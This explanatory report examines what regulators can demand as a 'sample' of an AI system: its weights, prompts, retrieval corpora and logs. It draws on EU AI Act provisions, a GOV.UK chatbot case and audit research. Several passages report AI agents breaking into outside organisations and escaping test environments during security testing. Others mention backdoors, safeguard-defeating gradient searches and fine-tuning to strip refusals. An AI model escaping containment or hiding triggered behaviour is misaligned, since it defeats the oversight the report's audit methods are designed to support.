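# What counts as a sample of an AI system for regulatory inspection

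## From a unit on a bench to a running AI service

Public authorities check products already on sale, such as toys, toasters, food and medicines. This is called market surveillance, and much of it starts from a sample, meaning whatever an inspector obtains and examines to judge the product the public uses. The sample for a toaster is a toaster, but it is much harder to say what the sample is for an AI system. An AI system consists of one or more AI models (trained networks, each stored as a large file of numbers) and the software, instructions and data that turn them into a product. Often several companies hold these parts, and any of them can change its part without telling the others.

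The law already gives inspectors powers to take samples. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of product testing, an assessor may examine a product, a service, a system, a body of data, or any combination of them. The difficulty is the practical one of deciding what to ask for and what can be proved from the sample obtained.

### How inspectors sample a physical product

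In Europe an inspector usually takes samples unannounced, so that the seller cannot set aside a unit that is better than the rest. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by the EU's surveillance authorities for their own staff, sets out the routine. The inspector picks the unit in a shop, in a warehouse or online, and records where and when, with photographs and signatures. The packaging must rule out tampering. The number of units depends on the suspected fault. If a machine's design lacks a safety guard, one unit is enough, because every other unit lacks it too. Tests that destroy the product require more units, and under some national laws the inspector may have to keep another one under seal for independent testing.

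That spare matters when the owner disputes the result. British port health officers normally divide a food sample into three parts, according to *Retesting Failed Laboratory Samples* (2013), a note from the Suffolk Coastal Port Health Authority. The officers' laboratory tests one part, and the importer may send another to a different accredited laboratory. If the two results disagree, the Government Chemist can analyse the third part, and that result binds everyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must give the owner part of an official sample on request, so its investigators collect enough for both sides where that rule applies.

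The authority then applies the verdict on the unit to the whole type. Under the EU's energy-label rules for smartphones, published on EUR-Lex, the authority tests a single phone for most measurements. If its battery endurance per charge falls more than 3 per cent short of the declared figure, the authority tests three more phones and takes the average. If the average also falls short, the model and all equivalent models fail. Under the European guide, the authority must show that the units it took are faulty, and the company must show that the fault is limited to those units.

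Inspecting a physical product by sample rests on four assumptions. Units of a type are *interchangeable*, so a fault in one counts against the others. The unit is *complete*, meaning that everything that determines its behaviour is inside it. It is *stable* in storage, so a toaster sealed in March is the same in June. Finally, *custody is harmless*, because keeping a toaster in an evidence room endangers nobody.

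Ordinary goods break these assumptions too, though usually one at a time, and inspectors have found a workaround for each. Salmonella spreads unevenly through a consignment, so, as SCPHA warns, a clean result from the importer's portion does not clear the food. Fireworks need authorised storage. A large machine can stay at the customer's site, under seal, while the inspector examines it there. A phone's battery life depends on its operating system, which changes with every update, so the EU rules specify the version that was on the phone when it went on the market. The FDA has a "documentary sample" for articles that are too large, fixed in place or no longer available. The investigator collects labels, photographs, production records and shipping papers to represent the goods, without taking the goods themselves. An AI system is awkward to sample because it tends to need all these workarounds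 at once.

### The parts that a request passes through

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that deployed AI systems rarely consist of a single model. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, is an unusually well documented case. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it, and Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that it opened that May to everyone on the app, which had 563,000 registered users. Most of the details below about its parts come from *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 public record by DSIT, the department GDS belongs to. The order of the parts varies slightly between systems.

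Routing software decides which model or procedure handles each request. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a language model that separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that the guidance can answer. The operator, the organisation that offers the service to the public, usually controls this kind of routing. But when a model company switches between several of its own models under one product name, the operator may not know which one answered. Interchangeability is therefore the first thing lost, because two people using the same product can reach different models or procedures.

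Filters check the text that goes into the model and the answer that comes out. GOV.UK Chat rejects a question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, and it uses another language model to check each draft answer for unsuitable advice, tone or quality. Operators usually hold the filters, though a cloud or model company may add its own. A model tested without its filters can produce answers that the public would never see, so the model alone is not a complete sample.

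The system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. GDS uses it to tell the model to answer only from official guidance and in the government's house style. The operator or its contractor writes and holds the prompt and can rewrite it in minutes, so it is not stable. Holding a copy is also a security risk. GDS published its chatbot's code but kept the prompts private because its own testers found that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage in making the system misbehave (Government Digital Service, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025).

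Many systems then search a retrieval corpus, a store of documents, and pass the most relevant passages to the model. The corpus behind GOV.UK Chat held about 100,000 web pages in October 2025, split into about 700,000 passages. It changes daily because the publishing software sends it the new text whenever a department publishes or updates a page. The operator normally holds the corpus. It is probably the least stable part of the system, and the people who edit it may not know they are changing an AI system.

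The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the code that runs these steps in order. In more elaborate systems, it also gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The operator or a contractor holds it. If a scaffold can look up a claimant's file or call another company's software, the answer depends on the state of those outside systems at that moment, which a copy of the code does not include. This makes a complete sample harder to obtain than filters do, because an inspector could at least collect the filters.

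The text then reaches the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into probabilities for its output. In two respects, the weights are the easiest part of the system to sample, because a copy is exact and does not change in storage. But an inspector can learn little about the product from the weights without the parts around them, and holding a copy is risky because anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Unless the company that trained the model has published the weights, it therefore usually keeps them or places them with a cloud company on terms it sets. GDS uses one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's hosting service.

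Serving software covers the programs, numerical precision, sampling settings and hardware that run the weights. The sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is, so the same question can get two different answers a minute apart. A cloud company or the model company controls this layer. The record for GOV.UK Chat lists an exact model version and Amazon's Irish region, with "cross-regional inference", which lets Amazon run a request in another region's data centre. This again reduces interchangeability, in a way the operator cannot see.

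The last item is the log, the stored record of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. According to the privacy notice for the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS keeps questions, answers and details of the individual model responses for 12 months, and clearing a conversation on a phone does not remove it from the servers. Keeping such a log can harm the people in it, and how complete it is depends on what somebody chose to record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a set of questions for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, including whether the log identifies an outside model and its version, so that an investigator can later work out what that model contributed to the result.

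No one in this chain has access to everything. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) finds that an organisation renting its model controls its own case data and can log inputs and outputs, but cannot access the weights or internal traces, or stop the vendor from updating the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, name three levels of access. The model company has white-box access and can examine the internals. The operator has grey-box access to prompts, documents and logs, but not to the weights. An outside regulator typically starts with black-box access, able only to send inputs and read outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues are more hopeful and place regulators at grey-box or white-box access. Both accounts can be right, because the first describes the access a regulator has on arrival and the second describes what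 it may get once a company cooperates or is legally compelled to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what companies could open to auditors, from routing policies and system prompts to logs and privacy-preserving access to weights.

### An invented case: the benefits chatbot

In this invented case, a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. A contractor built it on a model that the city licenses from a model company, and a cloud company hosts the model. On 3 March, a claimant who was refused housing support asks how long she has to appeal. The chatbot answers two months, but the correct answer is one month. She appeals on 14 April, the city rejects her appeal as late, and she complains. An inspector arrives on 20 April.

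| Part | Holder | On 3 March | On 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and filters | Contractor | Original rules | Same rules |
| System prompt | Contractor | Original text | New text since 27 March, asking for shorter answers |
| Retrieval corpus | City | Old page on appeals | Corrected page since 12 March |
| Scaffold | Contractor | Original release | Newer release |
| Weights | Model company | Known to the city by product name only | Same product name |
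| Serving software | Cloud company | Unknown to the city | Unknown to the city |
| Log entry for the claimant | Contractor | Question, answer, time and titles of retrieved pages | Still available |

The city has no configuration record, which would list the version and settings of every part in use at a given time. The contractor pieced the table together from emails and release notes.

The old page may have been out of date, the search may have fetched a page about a different benefit with a two-month limit, or the model may have misread the right page. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a comparable scenario in which a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They list five plausible causes, including a corrupted document, a model update and poisoned training data. The adviser's firm can check the documents and replay events against the components it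 controls, but only the model company has the inside access needed to test whether poisoned training data was the cause.

A fault in a running AI service can appear and be fixed within seven weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming product, Claude Code. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and on 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to write less, which hurt the quality of the code. It had undone all three by 20 April. The interface through which other companies' software calls the same models was unaffected throughout. An inspector who arrived on 20 April would have found none of these faults, whether they tested the models through that interface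 or tested the newly updated product. Even Anthropic, with full access to every part of the system, could not at first reproduce the complaints.

### Fidelity, reproducibility and security

The inspector in the invented case needs three things from a sample. *Fidelity* is how closely the sample behaves like the deployed system. *Reproducibility* means the inspector can run a recorded input through the sample again and check whether it produces the recorded output or, where chance plays a part, how often it does. *Security* means that taking, moving and examining the sample does not expose the weights, the prompts or the people in the logs.

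Fidelity has to be judged against the service on a particular date, which brings it into conflict with reproducibility. If the inspector types the claimant's question into the live chatbot on 20 April, the test matches what the public gets that day about as closely as possible. The chatbot now has the corrected page behind it, so it will probably answer one month. That answer helps in deciding whether the service may stay open, but it is nearly useless for the complaint. To reproduce the service of 3 March, the contractor would have to restore the old page, prompt and scaffold, and the result would be a system that no citizen now uses. The contractor can also make repeated runs agree more often by reducing the randomness in the choice of words, but claimants do not get the chatbot with those settings.

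Replay also needs the exact input. The claimant may have mentioned her name, her illness and the date of her refusal letter earlier in the conversation, and all of it went to the model. Removing those details protects her privacy, but it changes the input and may remove the date the model used to work out the deadline. A different answer on replay would therefore prove little.

A full copy of the system on the inspector's own machines would be the most faithful and reproducible sample, provided its parts date from 3 March. But it would also create another place from which the model company's most valuable file, the contractor's prompts and other claimants' conversations could leak. The city's lawyers would much rather offer the inspector an account on the live service. This would expose none of that material, but it can no longer show how the system worked with the old page.

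## What the law lets an inspector demand

The inspector in the invented benefits case wants the old web page, the old prompt, the claimant's whole conversation and the version of the model that answered her. Whether anyone has to hand these over depends on which law applies and whom it binds. The European Union has two sets of rules for this. One comes from product safety and treats an AI system like any other product. The other, in use since August 2026, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

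### Taking a sample of software

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) is the EU's general law on checking goods already on sale. Article 14(4)(j) requires every member state to let its inspectors acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if they wish, then inspect them and reverse-engineer them, which means taking them apart to find out how they work. Under Article 14(4)(a), inspectors may demand documents, technical specifications and data, wherever the company stores them, and take copies. They may also demand access to embedded software, such as the program inside a washing machine, if they need it to judge compliance. Every demand must be proportionate, and a member state may require its inspectors to go to court first.

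The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, applies all this to AI by making the word "product" in the 2019 regulation include every AI system within the Act's scope. An inspector may therefore acquire a sample of an AI system, but neither law defines what that is. "Sample" is not among the 26 terms the 2019 regulation defines. The regulation requires laboratory checks to be based on "adequate samples". It also lets the Commission set the number of samples for types of product that repeatedly cause serious problems, which only makes sense if samples can be counted.

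Article 74(5) gives the best hint of what counts as a sample, because it allows inspectors to use their sampling power remotely. A sample of an AI system can then be something an inspector obtains without a visit or a delivery, and an account on the live service seems to fit. An account also suits the use of a cover identity, because an inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer gets what customers get. However, it offers little to reverse-engineer. The inspector can send questions and read answers, and may even get the chatbot to reveal part of its prompt, but has no direct access to the system's internals.

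Lawmakers still think of AI systems as units. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble covers high-risk systems, which have the strictest duties. If one "individual unit" of such a system was lawfully on the market before those duties begin, the company may keep supplying other units of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change. This makes sense for AI inside mass-produced machines, but it is harder to apply to the city's chatbot, which can be counted as one running service or as many copies as there are open conversations. The chatbot's answer about appeals probably changed on 12 March, when somebody corrected a web page, and few people would call that a change of design.

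### Documents, data and source code

For high-risk systems, Article 74 adds two rights of access, each with its own conditions. The provider must give inspectors full access to the documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, so far as these are relevant and necessary for the inspectors' work. Inspectors may get this access remotely where appropriate, subject to security safeguards.

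An inspector can get source code only by making a reasoned request and meeting two conditions. The code must be necessary for judging whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the inspector must already have exhausted the tests and audits possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

These categories suit a company that collects data, trains a model and sells it, but they fit a modern chatbot badly. A system prompt is ordinary prose, but developers often store it with the code. If it counts as documentation, the inspector may read it at the start; if it counts as source code, the inspector may read it only after everything else has failed. The Government Digital Service published its code but not its system prompt. A retrieval corpus is not obviously data "used for the development" of a system, because the system reads it while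 running. To get the corpus, the inspector would do better to rely on the general power to demand data in the 2019 regulation.

Article 74 does not mention weights. An inspector could argue that they are data, or part of the software. But the Commission's later rules for general-purpose models list weights and source code as separate items, which makes it harder to argue that a right to one includes the other.

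The provider must give the inspector access to documents and data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces the Act's definition of a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The city is probably the provider if the chatbot carries its name, even though the contractor wrote the prompt and holds the log. The inspector can require the city to produce the prompt and the log. Whether the city can get them from the contractor depends on their contract, which is unlikely to give the city the weights.

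The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, an inspector who asks for source code has no binding requirements to check it against. The benefits chatbot may also never count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, but a chatbot that only explains how to appeal probably falls outside it. The inspector would then have only the general powers, and would have to connect each demand to a duty in the Act. For an ordinary chatbot, those duties may amount to little more than telling people that they are talking to a machine. Giving a wrong deadline is serious for the claimant, but it is not in itself a breach of the AI Act.

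### National inspectors and the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of AI systems whose model and software come from the same company or group, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. An example is a chat product that a model company builds on its own model. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. By exception, national authorities supervise some systems, including those in critical infrastructure and the courts. This arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

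Under Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, the AI Office has every power of a national inspector and some of its own. It may order a company to give access to an AI system, explain the system, and keep all the data and documents the office needs to judge compliance. If a product's parts change weekly, the order to keep records may be more useful than access, though it cannot recover prompts that were never saved. If a company ignores a binding request for information, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover.

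The office can also send a "simple request". The company may decline to answer, but it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, but only in the Union. For a company with its servers and staff in America, the power to inspect remotely is therefore more useful.

The national authority still supervises the city's chatbot, because the system and the model come from different companies. It can question the city but has no comparable power over the model company. Under Article 75(3), if an inspector cannot finish investigating a high-risk system for lack of information about the model, the authority may ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This procedure does not let the inspector examine the model itself, and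 it is unavailable if the chatbot is not high-risk.

Inspectors have the least access when three or four companies share the parts of a product, even though that is when they most need help finding out which company caused the fault. They have the most access when one company makes the whole product and could answer most questions by itself.

### Access to a general-purpose model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may examine a general-purpose model to check whether the company is meeting its obligations, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, particularly after a formal warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. It may then request access through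 an API, the interface through which other software calls the model, or by other technical means, "including source code". Companies that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The phrase "other technical means" could cover almost anything, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, makes it more specific. The four paragraphs of its Article 2 come closer than anything else in EU law to describing a sample of an AI model.

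Under the first paragraph, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and set a deadline. It may also set minimum speeds and capacity, so that a company cannot comply by offering an interface too slow to run thousands of tests. The duty to name components protects the company against a demand for everything, but it also means the Commission must know that a component exists before it can request it. An outsider may not know that a second model screens the answers, or that requests go to different versions. The earlier information requests and the dialogue are presumably meant to uncover such details.

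The second paragraph lists what access may include:

- use of the model through an API;
- internal access;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction.

Access may also extend to every level that the company gives its own employees, and the wording allows for more. If an engineer at the company can read the model's internal activity during a conversation, the company will struggle to argue that an inspector should not be allowed to. The company must also avoid technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. However, all access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A suspicion that a model gives dangerous chemical advice would justify extensive testing, and perhaps access to a version without its safeguards, but hardly a copy of every file.

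The regulation does not define "system state". A sensible reading is everything the running model is working with at a given moment, including its input text and the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The input text includes the system prompt and any passages a search has just fetched. An inspector with this kind of access could read the prompt actually in use, whatever its legal category, and change one line of it to see whether the answer changes.

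Under the third paragraph, the Commission may require the company to switch off logging that could record what the inspectors do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A company that can read the test questions can prepare for them or work out what the Commission suspects. But some logging is part of how a product works. A chat service may store earlier messages as memory, or watch for abuse and move a suspicious account to stricter filters. Switching off these functions changes the system being tested. Switching off logging also removes the company's own record of the examination, so the inspectors need to keep a good one in case the company disputes the results.

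The last paragraph requires the company to give access without undue delay and to open all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. The Commission may send independent experts, who must meet independence and security conditions.

Most of this was already in the Commission's March draft. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the draft covered weights, hosting infrastructure and changes to the system's state. The final text gives companies at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, up from at least 14 in the draft.

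### Where the model ends

All of Article 2 concerns access to a *model*. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can become part of many "downstream systems or applications" (quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen's 2026 guide for staff at AI companies). This definition separates the model from the product around it. On a narrow reading, a company could hand over the weights and the software that runs them but refuse the prompts, filters and documents of its chat service because they belong to a system.

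That reading is weak for prompts and filters when they are part of the company's case for safety. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. If a company relies on a filter to block a dangerous capability, the Commission cannot judge whether the company has met that duty without testing the filter. The list in Article 2 is also open-ended and already includes hosting infrastructure, which is not part of the trained network. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, evaluators should have adequate documentation, which may include the system prompt. The Code concerns internal and external evaluators who test models for the companies, and does not settle what the Commission can demand. But it suggests that the AI Office could ask for the prompt as a document and avoid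 the argument about where a model ends.

The case for retrieval corpora is weaker. A model company does not need a city's web pages to run its model and may never hold the full collection. Even where the company runs its own search, the index is more naturally part of its chat product than of the model. The AI Office can still inspect the index as part of that product, because it supervises the product as a system.

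User logs are not part of a model on any ordinary reading, although company staff who investigate abuse may be able to read them. The term "employee-level" access could be read to include the logs, but the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the logs contain other people's conversations. A request for information is a more natural way to obtain them, and an order to retain data can stop the company from deleting them in the meantime. The AI Office can issue that order for products it supervises. The 2019 regulation lets national inspectors copy data, subject to data protection law, but its list of powers does not expressly include ordering a company to preserve data.

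On the readings that seem most plausible, the routes compare as follows.

| Part | A model company's own chatbot, under the AI Office | The city's chatbot, under a national inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A decision on model access can name them | No direct route; the AI Office may supply information if the system is high-risk |
| Serving software | The same decision, as hosting infrastructure or source code | The city cannot supply what the cloud company controls |
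| System prompt and filters | An order for access to the system, and probably the decision on the model | A demand to the city, with a possible dispute over source code |
| Retrieval corpus | An order for access to the system | A demand to the city for data |
| User logs | A demand for data and an order to retain it | A demand for data |

### What other countries ask for

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 largely removes the need to decide what a company must hand over. Under section 100, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms operate, or watch a test that Ofcom has ordered. Ofcom sees the live service with all its parts in place, and nothing valuable has to leave the company's machines. However, Ofcom keeps only notes and perhaps a recording, so it has no system to test again when a new question comes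 up. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so in its 2023 form it covered some chatbots but not others.

In China, "sample" has a statistical meaning. Under rules from 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment before launch. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, set out the method. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. The document later became the basis of a national standard. These requirements are far more definite than anything in EU law, and an inspector could repeat the tests. But much of what counts as unacceptable is political, and the company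 may do the assessment itself. The assessment covers the service only before launch, so it would not have caught a web page that went out of date months later.

American states have mostly required documents from developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Kodama and Chen summarise, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but cuts the normal reporting time to 72 hours. None of the duties in Kodama and Chen's summary lets an official examine a model.

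The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. The department could also request the interface or other implementation of the system, which matters because the product is more than a trained network.

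### The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious occasion to use Europe's powers over AI models came almost immediately. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, also during tests. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it could enforce the rules, Reuters reported through Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

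Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. Until then, access was voluntary. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

The Commission began by sending questions to AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September without naming the companies, and a spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

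In October it became clear that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both over the break-ins. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen described the requests in general terms, without naming the companies. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

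By 6 December the Commission had taken no further public steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. On that account, nobody had yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, so the lack of proceedings does not explain this. The Commission may be following the order in Article 92, which for questions of compliance requires it to seek information before demanding access.

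The Act may not cover the two incidents at all, a problem that better access would not solve. Both happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Stanciuc notes that lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a model on sale but would have no right to inspect the test environment from which its agents escaped.

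Even if the Act applies, inspectors would need the agents' tools, the test environment's settings and the logs of each agent's actions, as well as the model. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and every request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Under the Code of Practice, companies must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but an incident report may contain much less than the original logs.

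## Model weights

If the Commission demands access to a model, the hardest argument will probably be over the weights. An exact copy can be stored indefinitely, but the weights determine less of a product's behaviour than one might expect.

### What the file fixes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network uses its weights to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the tokens. The serving software then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The weights and the network's design therefore determine the probabilities for any input, but not how the software picks a token.

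Suppose the model behind the city's benefits chatbot gives the correct deadline, "one" month, a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one, "two" months, a probability of 0.3. If the software always takes the most likely token, no claimant gets the wrong deadline. If it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, three in ten do. Many services use a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the formula is applied. At a temperature of 0.5, the share falls to about 16 per cent. An inspector with only the weights can calculate the 0.3 probability but not how many claimants got the wrong deadline.

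The file also lacks the model's input, which includes the system prompt and any retrieved documents. A chat model's input needs special markers that show where each person's turn begins and ends, and the model may behave oddly if they are wrong. Even a trivial instruction can affect a model's performance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a short prompt that the company supplies. The prompt asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

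Companies often round a model's weights so that it takes less memory and costs less to run. Rounding slightly changes the model's output probabilities, so an inspector with the genuine weights can still run something a little different from what customers get. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with 16 bits for each weight, but seems to serve its own users a version with 8.

### What an inspector can do with the weights

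The simplest advantage of having the weights is that inspectors can test the model on their own machines as many times as time and money allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a service's rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an inspector needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the exact wording of the answer is known, the inspector can instead calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But the same dangerous advice can be worded in countless ways, so some sampling is usually still necessary.

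The inspector can also read *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers train small programs called probes to find patterns in them, such as one that tends to appear when the model lies. *Gradients* measure how much an output would change if a number in the model or its input changed slightly. In the benefits case, an inspector might infer from them that "two months" depended mostly on one sentence of the retrieved page. Inspectors can also use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, which is often more effective than guessing at prompts.

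Finally, the inspector can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information, and a little fine-tuning may get the model to provide it. This helps the inspector judge how much harm the model could do if misused. It is less useful for investigating a complaint about the chatbot, because the fine-tuned model is not the one that answered the claimant.

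Some companies offer part of this access without handing over the weights file, for example by returning token probabilities with answers or letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. An inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs has none of this access.

### Is black-box access enough?

The best-known argument for going beyond queries is in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2024. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, still rely on it heavily. As they restate it, there are far too many possible inputs for sampling to cover, so the result depends on the inspector's skill at prompting. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the inspector may have asked the wrong questions. The problem is worst with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input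 contains a particular trigger, which anyone is unlikely to type by accident.

Companies object that deeper access could expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that inspectors could use many white-box tools through an interface while the weights stayed on the company's servers, or could work on the company's premises under contract.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that auditors should always get black-box access, and that any further access should depend on what the audit is meant to establish. Their main reason is that an output is definitely something the system did, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. Biased training data, for example, does not prove that the finished product is biased. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap, reveal no code, and still work after the company retrains the model or replaces it with a different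 kind.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide what more is necessary. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and whoever disputes it carries the burden of proof. The auditor also sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, then works out statistically which evidence could overturn the presumption. A few thousand answers will settle whether a city's chatbot gives the right deadline 99 per cent of the time, as the city promises, and the weights add almost nothing. But no realistic number of answers could disprove a company's claim that its model has no backdoor, so the inspector has a good case for seeing more.

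Casper's position and Cen and Alur's are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The practical difference is that Casper thinks the company should explain why it withholds the model's internals, while Cen and Alur think the inspector should explain why queries are not enough. The EU's implementing regulation is closer to Cen and Alur's view, since it requires all access to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

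### Three simulated audits

How much internal access helps is partly an empirical question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tries to measure it by simulating three audits, each with a probe in place of the inspector. The simulations varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, with size representing computing power.

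At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of the token probabilities. Further levels added the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

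| Audit | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

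A classifier here is a model that answers yes or no. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average answers for two groups of people. For example, a model that approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other has a gap of 0.15. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error in estimating the gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

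In the second audit, the inspector submits one input, and a dishonest company returns the model's response to another, chosen to give the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries.

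Internal access improved the probes' performance. On average, the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may keep traces of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so many of the probes would have performed poorly in an inspection even with full access.

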